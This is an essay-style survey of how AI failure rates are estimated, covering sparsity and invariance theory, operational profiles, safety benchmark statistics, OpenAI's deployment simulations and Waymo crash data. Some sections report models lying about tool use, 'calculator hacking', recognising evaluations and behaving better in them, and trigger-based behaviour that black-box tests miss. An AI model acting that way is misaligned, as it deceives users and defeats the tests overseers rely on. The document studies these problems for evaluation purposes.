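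*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) considers a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. A rule that answers according to the animal fits this training data, but so does a rule that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both fit equally well, yet hardly anyone would expect the network to fail on a photograph where that pixel is yellow.

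They compare this with a puzzle from Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. The emeralds examined so far support "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. The natural reply is that "green" is simpler. Goodman answered that people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date, then green) would find "green" more complicated, since they could define it only by mentioning a date.

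Aaronson and colleagues propose that learners should prefer sparse rules, which depend on few features. A rule that predicts a stone's colour from the kind of stone uses one feature, while the grue rule also uses the date. They then prove when a sparse rule will carry over to new data. Let f be the correct rule and h the learned one, each depending on at most k of n features, and let A be the set of features that either rule uses. Suppose the number of training examples, m, satisfies

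m ≥ C · (d + k log n) / ε · log( 1 / (δε) )

where C is a constant and d is the VC dimension (the measure of flexibility used earlier) of the rules available for any k features. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every sparse rule that fits all the training examples will be wrong on at most a share ε of the test cases, provided that the features in A have the same joint distribution in training and testing. All the other features can change in any way.

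The proof is short. Whether h and f disagree about an input depends only on the features in A. These features have the same joint distribution in training and testing, so h and f disagree equally often in both. The standard theory guarantees that disagreements are rare on the training distribution, so they are rare on the test distribution too.

This guarantee covers cases where the bound from the chain-of-thought study was uninformative. The total variation distance between training and test data can be 1, as when every training photograph has a red pixel and every test photograph has a yellow one. Not knowing in advance which features matter also makes little difference. If five out of 10,000 features matter, k log n is about 46, and doubling the number of features adds only about 3.5.

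The set A has to include the features that the learned rule uses, even if they don't affect the correct answer. Suppose the right answer is always x₁, and x₂ is 0 throughout training. A rule that answers x₁ when x₂ is 0 and the opposite of x₁ when x₂ is 1 fits the training data perfectly. If x₂ is always 1 in testing, the rule is always wrong. Two models with the same training data and the same test score can therefore generalize to different kinds of new data.

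The theorem gives a principled choice for the description d in the measure r(x; P, d), namely the features in A. A dog in a raincoat is then familiar to a classifier that relies on the shape of the head and unfamiliar to one that relies on grass. We can state which features a rule uses without knowing where it fails, so this choice is not circular. But the theorem does not determine the population P. It compares training data with a test distribution that someone has to specify, and it limits the average error over that distribution rather than the error on one input. Also, nobody can list the features that a large language model's answers, or the correct answers, depend on.

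Goodman's reply also still applies, because the number of features a rule uses depends on how we record the data. Aaronson and colleagues assume that experience comes divided into distinguished features, such as sights and sounds. They also extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few directions in the space of features, so rotating the coordinates makes no difference.

That extension does not remove the grue problem. If we record each stone by the date and by a feature that is 1 for emeralds before 2030 and for sapphires afterwards, the grue rule needs one feature and the green rule needs two. No rotation turns this record into the usual one. Density had a similar weakness, since it depended on the coordinates chosen for an image.

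Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the theorem with census data. They trained simple models to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them in Texas. The data had 711 columns, many of them unrelated to the standard features for predicting income. A penalty on each model's weights controlled how many columns it used.

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
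|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

When the number of columns rose from 102 to 702, accuracy fell by more than 9 points in Texas but hardly changed in California, so a test on Californians alone would not have revealed the drop. Aaronson and colleagues treat this as an association rather than a test of the theorem, because they compared the two states one feature at a time and do not know which features the correct rule uses. Part of the drop may have occurred because some columns stood for categories found only in California and were therefore zero for every Texan.

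### Invariance instead of probability

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) argues that a statement's probability under the training data is a poor guide to whether it is true. If a corpus repeated "the capital of France is Berlin" often enough, a well-trained model would give that sentence a high probability, so it would be in distribution despite being false. Conversely, an improbable statement can be true. Any particular person is unlikely to win the lottery, yet somebody wins most weeks. Lopez-Paz proposes judging a claim by its invariance, meaning whether it holds across different environments. For example, we trust that Paris is the capital because we get the same answer from encyclopedias, newspapers and teachers.

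A small example shows how an invariant rule differs from the most accurate one. An input X₁ varies around zero with standard deviation e. The target Y is X₁ plus noise with the same standard deviation, and a second input X₂ is Y plus noise with standard deviation 1. The value of e differs between environments. The most accurate linear rule is

Y ≈ X₁ / (e² + 1) + X₂ · e² / (e² + 1)

Its weights change with e. If we use X₁ alone, the best rule is Y ≈ X₁ in every environment. We can calculate the effect of fitting a rule where e is 3 and using it where e is 0.1.

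| Rule | Average squared error, e = 3 | Average squared error, e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 X₁ + 0.9 X₂ (best where e = 3) | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| X₁ (invariant) | 9.00 | 0.01 |

The invariant rule is ten times worse in the first environment and about eighty times better in the second. Anyone choosing between the two rules needs to know where the chosen rule will be used.

Relying on invariance brings back the reference class problem, as Lopez-Paz largely acknowledges. A relation can be invariant under some changes and not others, so the philosopher James Woodward holds that a claim of invariance is incomplete until we specify the changes. Hájek similarly claims that a probability needs a condition. Lopez-Paz also quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who finds no "golden recipe" for choosing environments in social science, where defining the population of reference and its subpopulations is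 a major challenge.

The practical evidence for invariance is also limited. Invariant risk minimisation, a method that Lopez-Paz helped to develop, looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. Lopez-Paz concedes that there was little evidence that it outperformed ordinary training. The new proposal for language models is to ask the same question under several framings, such as the perspectives of three medical specialists, and keep what the answers have in common. This is a sketch without results. Lopez-Paz also points out that it can't expose errors shared by the whole training corpus, so a model trained to answer "Berlin" might do so under every framing.

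The main objection is that a model with enough data would encounter every pattern in every environment and would not need a separate principle of invariance. Lopez-Paz replies that the world keeps producing new environments, so models will always be used partly out of distribution. That is probably true, but new environments do not always cause failures. By the sparsity theorem, a change is harmless if it does not affect the features that the learned rule and the correct rule depend on.

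### Easy for people and unreliable for models

People often call a prompt ordinary because they would find it easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, in families of four closely related ones. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

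The five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They sometimes succeeded on every family of related prompts, but on average they were consistently right, across repeated attempts and the prompts in a family, on only 85.8 percent of families. On the other one in seven or so, a model could do the task but not reliably. If out of distribution meant "the model gets it wrong", a prompt could move in and out of distribution from one attempt to the next.

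Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. One might expect the opposite, since reading colours off a sign takes no special knowledge and these models can solve very difficult mathematical problems.

The scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose the prompts partly for their difficulty to models. A prompt could be the first in a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, and only if the failure would seem absurd to people. This selection resembles the one in OODBench, but it doesn't weaken the narrower finding that good models can be unreliable at tasks people find easy.

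School exams also show that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranks 18 Vietnamese exams by the average marks of human candidates and by the marks of several models. The correlation between the candidates' ranking and Qwen3.5-27B's was 0.04. Candidates found the 2025 mathematics exam hardest, averaging 4.78 out of 10, but the model scored 10. Relative to the candidates, the model did worst in history, where they averaged 6.52. With only 18 exams, the study could have missed a moderate correlation.

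The relationship may also vary from model to model. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares models' errors on mathematics questions from Korea's university entrance exam with the error rates of candidates nationwide, and finds that the pattern of agreement differs between model families. Giving a model more time to reason changed which questions it got right, as well as how many.

A task can therefore be routine for a model's users, and common in their messages, even if the model does not do it reliably. Staff at the help desk in Cardiff might find it easy to count the broken cups in a customer's photograph. They would still need to test the model on that task, even if it answers harder questions in Welsh well.

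## Safety claims about how often a model fails

A failure rate depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself, as the example of Welsh and English questions showed. To predict how often its assistant will fail customers, the help desk in Cardiff needs test results that apply to what those customers ask.

### The operational profile

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. They call the distribution of demands and conditions that a system meets in a specified use its operational profile. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to do its job, such as answering a question or shutting down an overheating reactor. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies this approach to language models. In the simplest case,

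probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) · F(x)

The sum runs over every possible demand x. P(x) is the probability of x under the operational profile, which the people who use the system determine. F(x) is determined by the system itself, and is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. If a language model's answers to the same question vary, F(x) is the probability that it fails on x.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 percent on another. From these scores, we can calculate its expected accuracy for two users who ask both kinds of question in different proportions.

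| Mix of questions | Correct answers | Chance of ten correct answers in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 80% from the first set, 20% from the second | 83.8% | 17% |
| 20% from the first set, 80% from the second | 62.3% | 0.9% |

The model is the same in both rows, but its failure rate more than doubles, from 16.2 to 37.7 percent. The last column assumes the questions are independent draws from the mix. Both mixes are illustrative, since nobody measured how often real users ask each kind of question.

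For the same reason, counting the faults in a system is a poor way to estimate its failure rate. A study of nine large IBM software products found that about a third of the known faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

Finding faults and estimating a failure rate therefore call for different test cases. Xingyu Zhao compares them to driving lessons and driving exams. An instructor makes the learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, whereas an examiner tries to see something like everyday driving. Many benchmarks consist of deliberately hard questions, so they are more like the lessons. A model's failure rate on such a benchmark may be much higher than its failure rate in everyday use, or lower if users regularly ask for something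 the benchmark leaves out.

### What a test with no failures establishes

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in a safety test. If its true failure rate on prompts of that kind is p, the chance that n independent prompts produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can reject any value of p for which this chance is below 5 percent. With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate is then at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

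*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to safety benchmarks. AdvBench, which is widely used, has 520 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A model that passes them all could still fail on up to 0.57 percent of such prompts, or one in 174. If it passes 2,100 prompts without a failure, the limit falls to 0.14 percent.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts reveal no failure | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
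|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Getting 520 clean results is about 14 times as likely if a model fails on 0.5 percent of prompts as if it fails on 1 percent, which makes them strong evidence for the lower rate. But they are only 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent.

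These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one of them, it will probably refuse the others too. A common correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 0.57 percent to about 2 percent. Kaur treats this correction as a rough approximation.

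A failure rate also depends on whether we count prompts or responses. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 test prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. We can therefore estimate what share of prompts lead to a harmful response within five attempts, but not the chance that a user who sends such a prompt once will receive one.

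None of these corrections help if people use the model for things the test didn't cover. As with the classifier trained only on adults' lung scans, finding no failures on a test distribution Q places no limit on the failure rate under P, the distribution of actual use, unless some further assumption links the two.

One could assume that no request is more than c times as probable in use as in the test. The failure rate in use would then be at most c times the rate in the test. If c is 10, passing all 520 prompts limits the failure rate in use to 5.7 percent, ten times the limit for the test itself. Anyone who makes this assumption would have to defend the choice of 10, which requires knowing how people use the model.

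Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. So the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, although their designers never intended them to. There is no large public collection of real attackers' prompts, so we don't know whether the benchmark prompts resemble them.

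### Correcting for an unrepresentative test

A test doesn't have to contain each kind of request in its real proportion, as long as the evaluator knows both sets of proportions. The evaluator can give each test case a weight, w(x) = P(x) / Q(x), and calculate

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · F(xᵢ)

The assistant in the earlier example fails on 2 percent of English questions and 30 percent of Welsh ones. A tester tries 500 questions in each language and sees 10 failures in English and 150 in Welsh, an overall failure rate of 16 percent. At a company where only 1 percent of questions are in Welsh, each English question gets a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, and each Welsh question gets 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The estimated failure rate is then (1.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 150) / 1,000, or about 2.3 percent. Weighting therefore lets the tester try many rare but risky requests without overstating how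 often they will lead to failures in use.

Reweighting works badly when the test contains too few cases of some kind. Suppose a test has 990 English questions and 10 Welsh ones, but half of the real questions are in Welsh. Each Welsh question then has a weight of 50, so a single failure in Welsh moves the estimate by 5 percentage points. By a standard measure of effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², these 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 40 unweighted ones. If the test contains no Welsh at all, reweighting can't help, because, as Xingyu Zhao writes, "Weighting cannot replace observations from excluded regions."

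The tester also has to decide which differences to correct for, which again means choosing how to describe the inputs. Weighting by language assumes that the Welsh questions in the test are like the ones customers send, but they may differ in ways that seem trivial. In experiments that Xingyu Zhao cites, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. If customers use a format that the test leaves out, weighting by language won't correct for it.

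### Forecasting failures from past conversations

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by taking test prompts from actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Software first removes identifying details from conversations that users had with an earlier model. OpenAI then picks user messages at random, cuts each conversation off after the chosen message, and has the new model write the next reply.

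Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment, invented facts and false statements about the results of a tool. The share of replies that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. The team later checks the forecast by grading real conversations with the released model in the same way.

The main study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes OpenAI's own employees, enterprise customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. It also excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the API, which other companies use to build products. If the help desk in Cardiff had built its assistant with the API, its messages would not be in the data. A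 conversation in which someone pasted a month of bank transactions into ChatGPT might be included, but not one in which they attached the transactions as a file.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, across nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 percent). The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

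Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed were in extremist content. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the tests predicted no change. In real traffic, the rate of unsafe answers was between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. The tests were too small to detect such a rare problem.

Forecasts of the rates themselves were less successful. Before examining the real results for GPT-5.4, the team registered the hypothesis that its forecasts would be more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The results did not support this. The forecasts were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but slightly less accurate on average, and the statistical test gave a p-value of 0.66, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The table shows six of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

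| Misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming the rate had not changed since GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. However, a retrospective check showed that an automated search of simulated replies would have found this behaviour before GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, was released.

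The simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. It therefore seems most useful for categories whose rates change, but a developer doesn't know before release which ones will. The team also compared its rate forecasts with estimates from Challenging Prompts. The results favoured the simulation (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing them and doesn't count it as confirmation.

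Williams and colleagues then separated two possible causes of error. People may have asked GPT-5.4 different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, and the simulation may not have reproduced ChatGPT's real conditions, such as its tools. To isolate the effect of different prompts, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from both periods under the same simulated conditions. With perfect simulated conditions, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, seem to have come mostly from the simulated conditions.

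Prompts from a few months earlier were therefore a tolerable substitute for future ones, at least for successive models in the same product. But a factor of 2.5 still matters to anyone who must keep a failure rate below a fixed limit. Usage and failure rates also keep changing after release. In the typical category, the failure rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

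Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat, the public collection that also supplied some of Olmo 3's post-training prompts. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9 percent of cases, they were right about which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Old public data can therefore give a rough idea of a model's failure rates. WildChat may work less well for other companies' models, since its users were talking to ChatGPT.

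All of these rates depend on the graders. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would add about 10 cases per 100,000, more than the measured rate for extremism or self-harm. Such errors would affect the forecast and the later measurement about equally, so the two could agree closely and both be wrong. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but comparing forecasts with results can't show how accurate the graders are.

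Sample size sets another limit. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing the failure.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Simulated deployments may also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, and its failure rate in the test would then understate its real failure rate. Reweighting can't correct for this if the clues that reveal a test appear in every test prompt and in hardly any real ones.

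Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour and asked it to classify each one as a test or real use. It classified at least 98.9 percent of records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. The main clue seemed to be format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases from traditional alignment tests, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018 percent of cases from real use. Simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three of the team's measures of evaluation awareness.

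Realism is harder to achieve when the model uses tools. An agent that edits code may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's employees. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge then compared real and simulated continuations of the same task. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these aids, the rate was only 11.6 percent.

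### The roads behind Waymo's crash rates

Driverless cars illustrate how a failure rate depends on the conditions of use. The driverless taxi company Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles in five US metropolitan areas. It reported that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

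The reduction varies widely by city. The table shows injury crashes per million miles, from Waymo's data up to March 2026.

| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 | 90% |
| Atlanta | 0.93 | 6.60 | 86% |
| Austin | 0.70 | 3.35 | 79% |
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 2.03 | 72% |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 | 62% |
| All five | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |

Most of the difference between San Francisco and Los Angeles comes from the human drivers. Waymo's rate is 30 percent higher in Los Angeles, while the human rate is three times as high in San Francisco. The overall reduction therefore depends on where the company sends its cars. With the rates in the table, a fleet that drove 80 percent of its miles in Los Angeles and the rest in San Francisco would have 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. With the proportions reversed, the reduction would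 be 88 percent.

Waymo reweights the human crash rates within each city towards the areas where its cars drive most. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't yet adjust for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. The comparison also depends on the type of crash counted. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent study of crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate overall, but higher than the human rate in Austin. Waymo's own figure for Austin counts injury crashes and includes later years, so the two results don't conflict.

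A driverless system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, including the area, road types and weather. An operational profile adds how often the system meets each condition. Waymo's human benchmarks cover only surface streets because the company has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison, so the 82 percent figure is not evidence about how its cars perform on freeways.

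This distinction became important in November 2026. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country, which it had offered in five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its service on surface streets continued.

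The regulator's finding is consistent with the low crash rates because it concerns different roads and a different kind of failure. A car can enter a closed lane without injuring anyone. The incidents also don't give us a failure rate. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that a count of incidents doesn't measure risk until someone specifies how many opportunities there were for them. To estimate how often Waymo's cars drive into construction zones, we would need to know how many they encountered. A regulator may still have good reason to act before anyone has that number, if workers are at risk.

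### Whether future use will follow the profile

Waymo can keep its cars off freeways, but a company that offers a general-purpose chat assistant has much less control over what people ask it. Mukundan and colleagues argue that this undermines claims about how often such an assistant will fail. Anyone can define a probability distribution over all possible prompts and calculate a failure rate from it, but future conversations may not follow that distribution. What people type depends on their own choices, the model's earlier answers, the design of the product and the work they are doing, and past conversations alone don't show how these will combine. Mukundan and colleagues see no defensible way to treat an average benchmark score as a guarantee unless someone can justify the link between the test data and future use.

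This objection seems correct, but the link can sometimes be justified. OpenAI's study tested it by making forecasts and comparing them with later conversations. Prompts from the previous model's users were a reasonable guide for most categories. This evidence covers one product over a few months, during which people could do roughly the same things with each new model. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If ChatGPT became able to make payments, for example, its users would start asking for things that no earlier conversation contains.

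Mukundan and colleagues accept that a distribution may be defensible when the task is narrow. Xingyu Zhao gives the example of an assistant that answers questions about disputed bills and can't change anyone's account. Its operator might accept it only if, with 95 percent confidence, fewer than 2.5 percent of conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice or the disclosure of private information. If testing gives an estimate of 1.8 percent with an upper limit of 2.9 percent, the operator should not accept the assistant yet, even though the estimate is below 2.5 percent. If the conversations were independent draws from the right population, testing 119 without a serious failure would be enough to meet this requirement.

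Such a claim also needs an expiry date. The company may change the model, the system prompt or the documents the assistant uses, and each change can alter F, the pattern of failures. New customers or a new pricing scheme can alter P, the pattern of use. A new grader can change the measured failure rate even if the assistant and its customers stay the same. Xingyu Zhao therefore recommends recording the version of each part, setting a review date and listing the changes that would require an earlier reassessment.

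An operator who doesn't know the operational profile can instead calculate the failure rate for a range of plausible ones. GPT-4o's failure rate on the two sets of reading questions is between 16.2 and 37.7 percent for any mix between 80/20 and 20/80. A company that can tolerate failures on 40 percent of questions could therefore use the model without knowing its exact mix, but one that can tolerate only 20 percent would first have to find out what its users ask.

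## Safety claims about inputs that no sample represents

A sample of past use supports a claim about future use only if the two are alike in ways that matter. To find out whether they are, a developer has to compare the particular test with the particular use. General arguments can't replace that comparison, though some people argue that past and future use are nearly always alike because models train on almost everything, and others argue that they never are because the world keeps changing.

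### The argument from coverage

*Statistical distribution is all you need*, an article on a personal website, compares training data to a basket of fruit. A model that learns from a basket of apples, bananas and a few oranges won't be able to handle a pineapple. The article proposes training language models on the full breadth of the internet to cover the broadest possible distribution.

Getting from there to a conclusion about safety takes three more steps, and each step is plausible only for a particular population.

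| Step | Population for which it is plausible |
|---|---|
| The training data contain nearly every kind of text | The raw web, described loosely by subject and type |
| So nearly everything people ask is in distribution | The traffic of a product whose users ask common kinds of question |
| A model handles in-distribution inputs as well as it handled the test | The population that the test items came from |
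| So test results carry over to use | A product whose traffic resembles the test |

The conclusion follows only if all four rows refer to the same population, and they usually don't. The bank statements, for example, were common on the web but rare in the filtered corpus. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may be ordinary in the pretraining data but rare among the example answers used in post-training. The model may then have the knowledge it needs and still not follow the instruction.

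A defender could widen the first step to include anything that recombines existing texts. The forum post *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* raises the question of what would then count as out of distribution. If almost nothing would, knowing that an input is in distribution gives almost no information about whether a model will succeed on it, because models do fail on some inputs. Reclassifying those inputs as out of distribution after the failure would make the definition circular again.

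Some inputs need information that was never in the training data, such as yesterday's news or a private contract. Wang and colleagues point out that a larger model would still lack this information. The model can look it up, but then the test also has to cover the search tool and the documents it returns.

A model can also behave badly on familiar inputs. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that even in distribution, trainers may not recognise good behaviour and may reward answers that graders want to hear. A model trained this way could give such answers even to ordinary questions, and the same graders would miss the problem when testing it.

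### The argument from novelty

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe defend the opposite view. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Human behaviour and its surroundings are complex systems, and such systems are non-ergodic.
2. Because of this, the data a model meets in use always differ from its training data.
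3. Learning theory guarantees good performance only if training, testing and use share one fixed distribution.
4. So test scores guarantee nothing about future performance, and machines will not cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training material.

A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average across many parallel runs. Landgrebe and Smith give a non-ergodic example, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 each round with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5 percent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 percent a round because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95.

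This gamble shows that non-ergodicity doesn't imply novelty. A player's wealth keeps reaching new levels, but the two multipliers have the same probabilities in every round, so anyone who learned those probabilities from past rounds would know them for the next one. Whether the next round is new therefore depends on whether we describe it by the player's wealth or by the multiplier. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are far less regular than this gamble. That may be true, but it is a claim about particular data, and non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish it.

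The last step also moves from the absence of a guarantee to a prediction of failure. Landgrebe and Smith express the difference between training data D₀ and deployment data D₁ as

D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀

Read as a statement about sets of cases, the claim is that deployment will always include something that training did not. If we describe inputs by their exact wording, this is almost always true, because nearly every long prompt is new. Yet the best models answered nearly all of the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly, and few of those prompts are likely to have appeared word for word in a training corpus. Models have also proved mathematical theorems that nobody had proved before, so the proofs can't have been in their training data. The prediction that models will fail on token sequences absent from training is therefore false as stated.

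A narrower prediction about unfamiliar tasks fits some of the evidence better. For example, models trained only by imitation failed on new pairs of letter operations, although reinforcement learning made a similar failure much less severe.

Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems on which OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026. The company had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some reference solutions from memory. When SWE-bench Pro came out in 2025, with harder tasks and code that is not public, leading models scored about 23 percent on it, compared with over 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

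These facts are weaker evidence than they seem. Memorised solutions inflate a score, but many of the flaws were tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the harder tasks explain part of the gap and that a bad benchmark doesn't show the ability is missing.

They don't specify which deployment D₁ describes. If it includes everything people will ever ask, some of it is certain to be new. If it includes only next month's messages to one help desk, perhaps none will be new in a way that affects the answers. OpenAI's simulated deployments predicted the direction of most large changes in misbehaviour, which would be surprising if test results never carried over to deployment.

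Even so, a test result carries over to a use only if something links the two. Past use often provides that link, but in several situations it can't.

### Users who look for failures

Suppose one possible message in a million makes an assistant reveal private data. Ordinary customers will hardly ever send such a message, but an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly and share it. The risk from attackers therefore depends on how hard such a message is to find, and its frequency in past traffic doesn't measure that.

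Testers can imitate attackers by adapting each prompt to the model's earlier replies. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the ones before it. A failed campaign's value as evidence depends on how often the same method succeeds against unsafe models and against acceptable ones. The table uses Kaur's illustrative rates.

| Test | Success rate against an unsafe model | Success rate against an acceptable model | How much likelier a clean result is if the model is acceptable |
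|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 1.3 times |
| 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 9 times |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 7.6 times |

One campaign that separates safe models from unsafe ones is more informative than five that break nearly every model. To estimate the success rate against unsafe models, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the fault they are testing for. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their methods expose the fault.

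A clean result still covers only attackers with comparable skill, time and access. Someone may invent a better method the following week.

### Rare triggers and the limits of black-box tests

A black-box test examines only a model's inputs and outputs. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far wrong such a test can go when a model behaves differently on a particular set of inputs, called triggers. The result uses two probabilities:

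- ε is the probability that a test input is a trigger.
- δ is the probability that an input in actual use is a trigger.

Imagine a safe model and an unsafe one that behave identically except on triggers. Let L be the difference between the unsafe model's failure rates on triggers and on other inputs. A tester draws m independent test inputs and uses any method at all to estimate the failure rate in use. For at least one of the two models, the average error of the estimate is at least

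(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)^m

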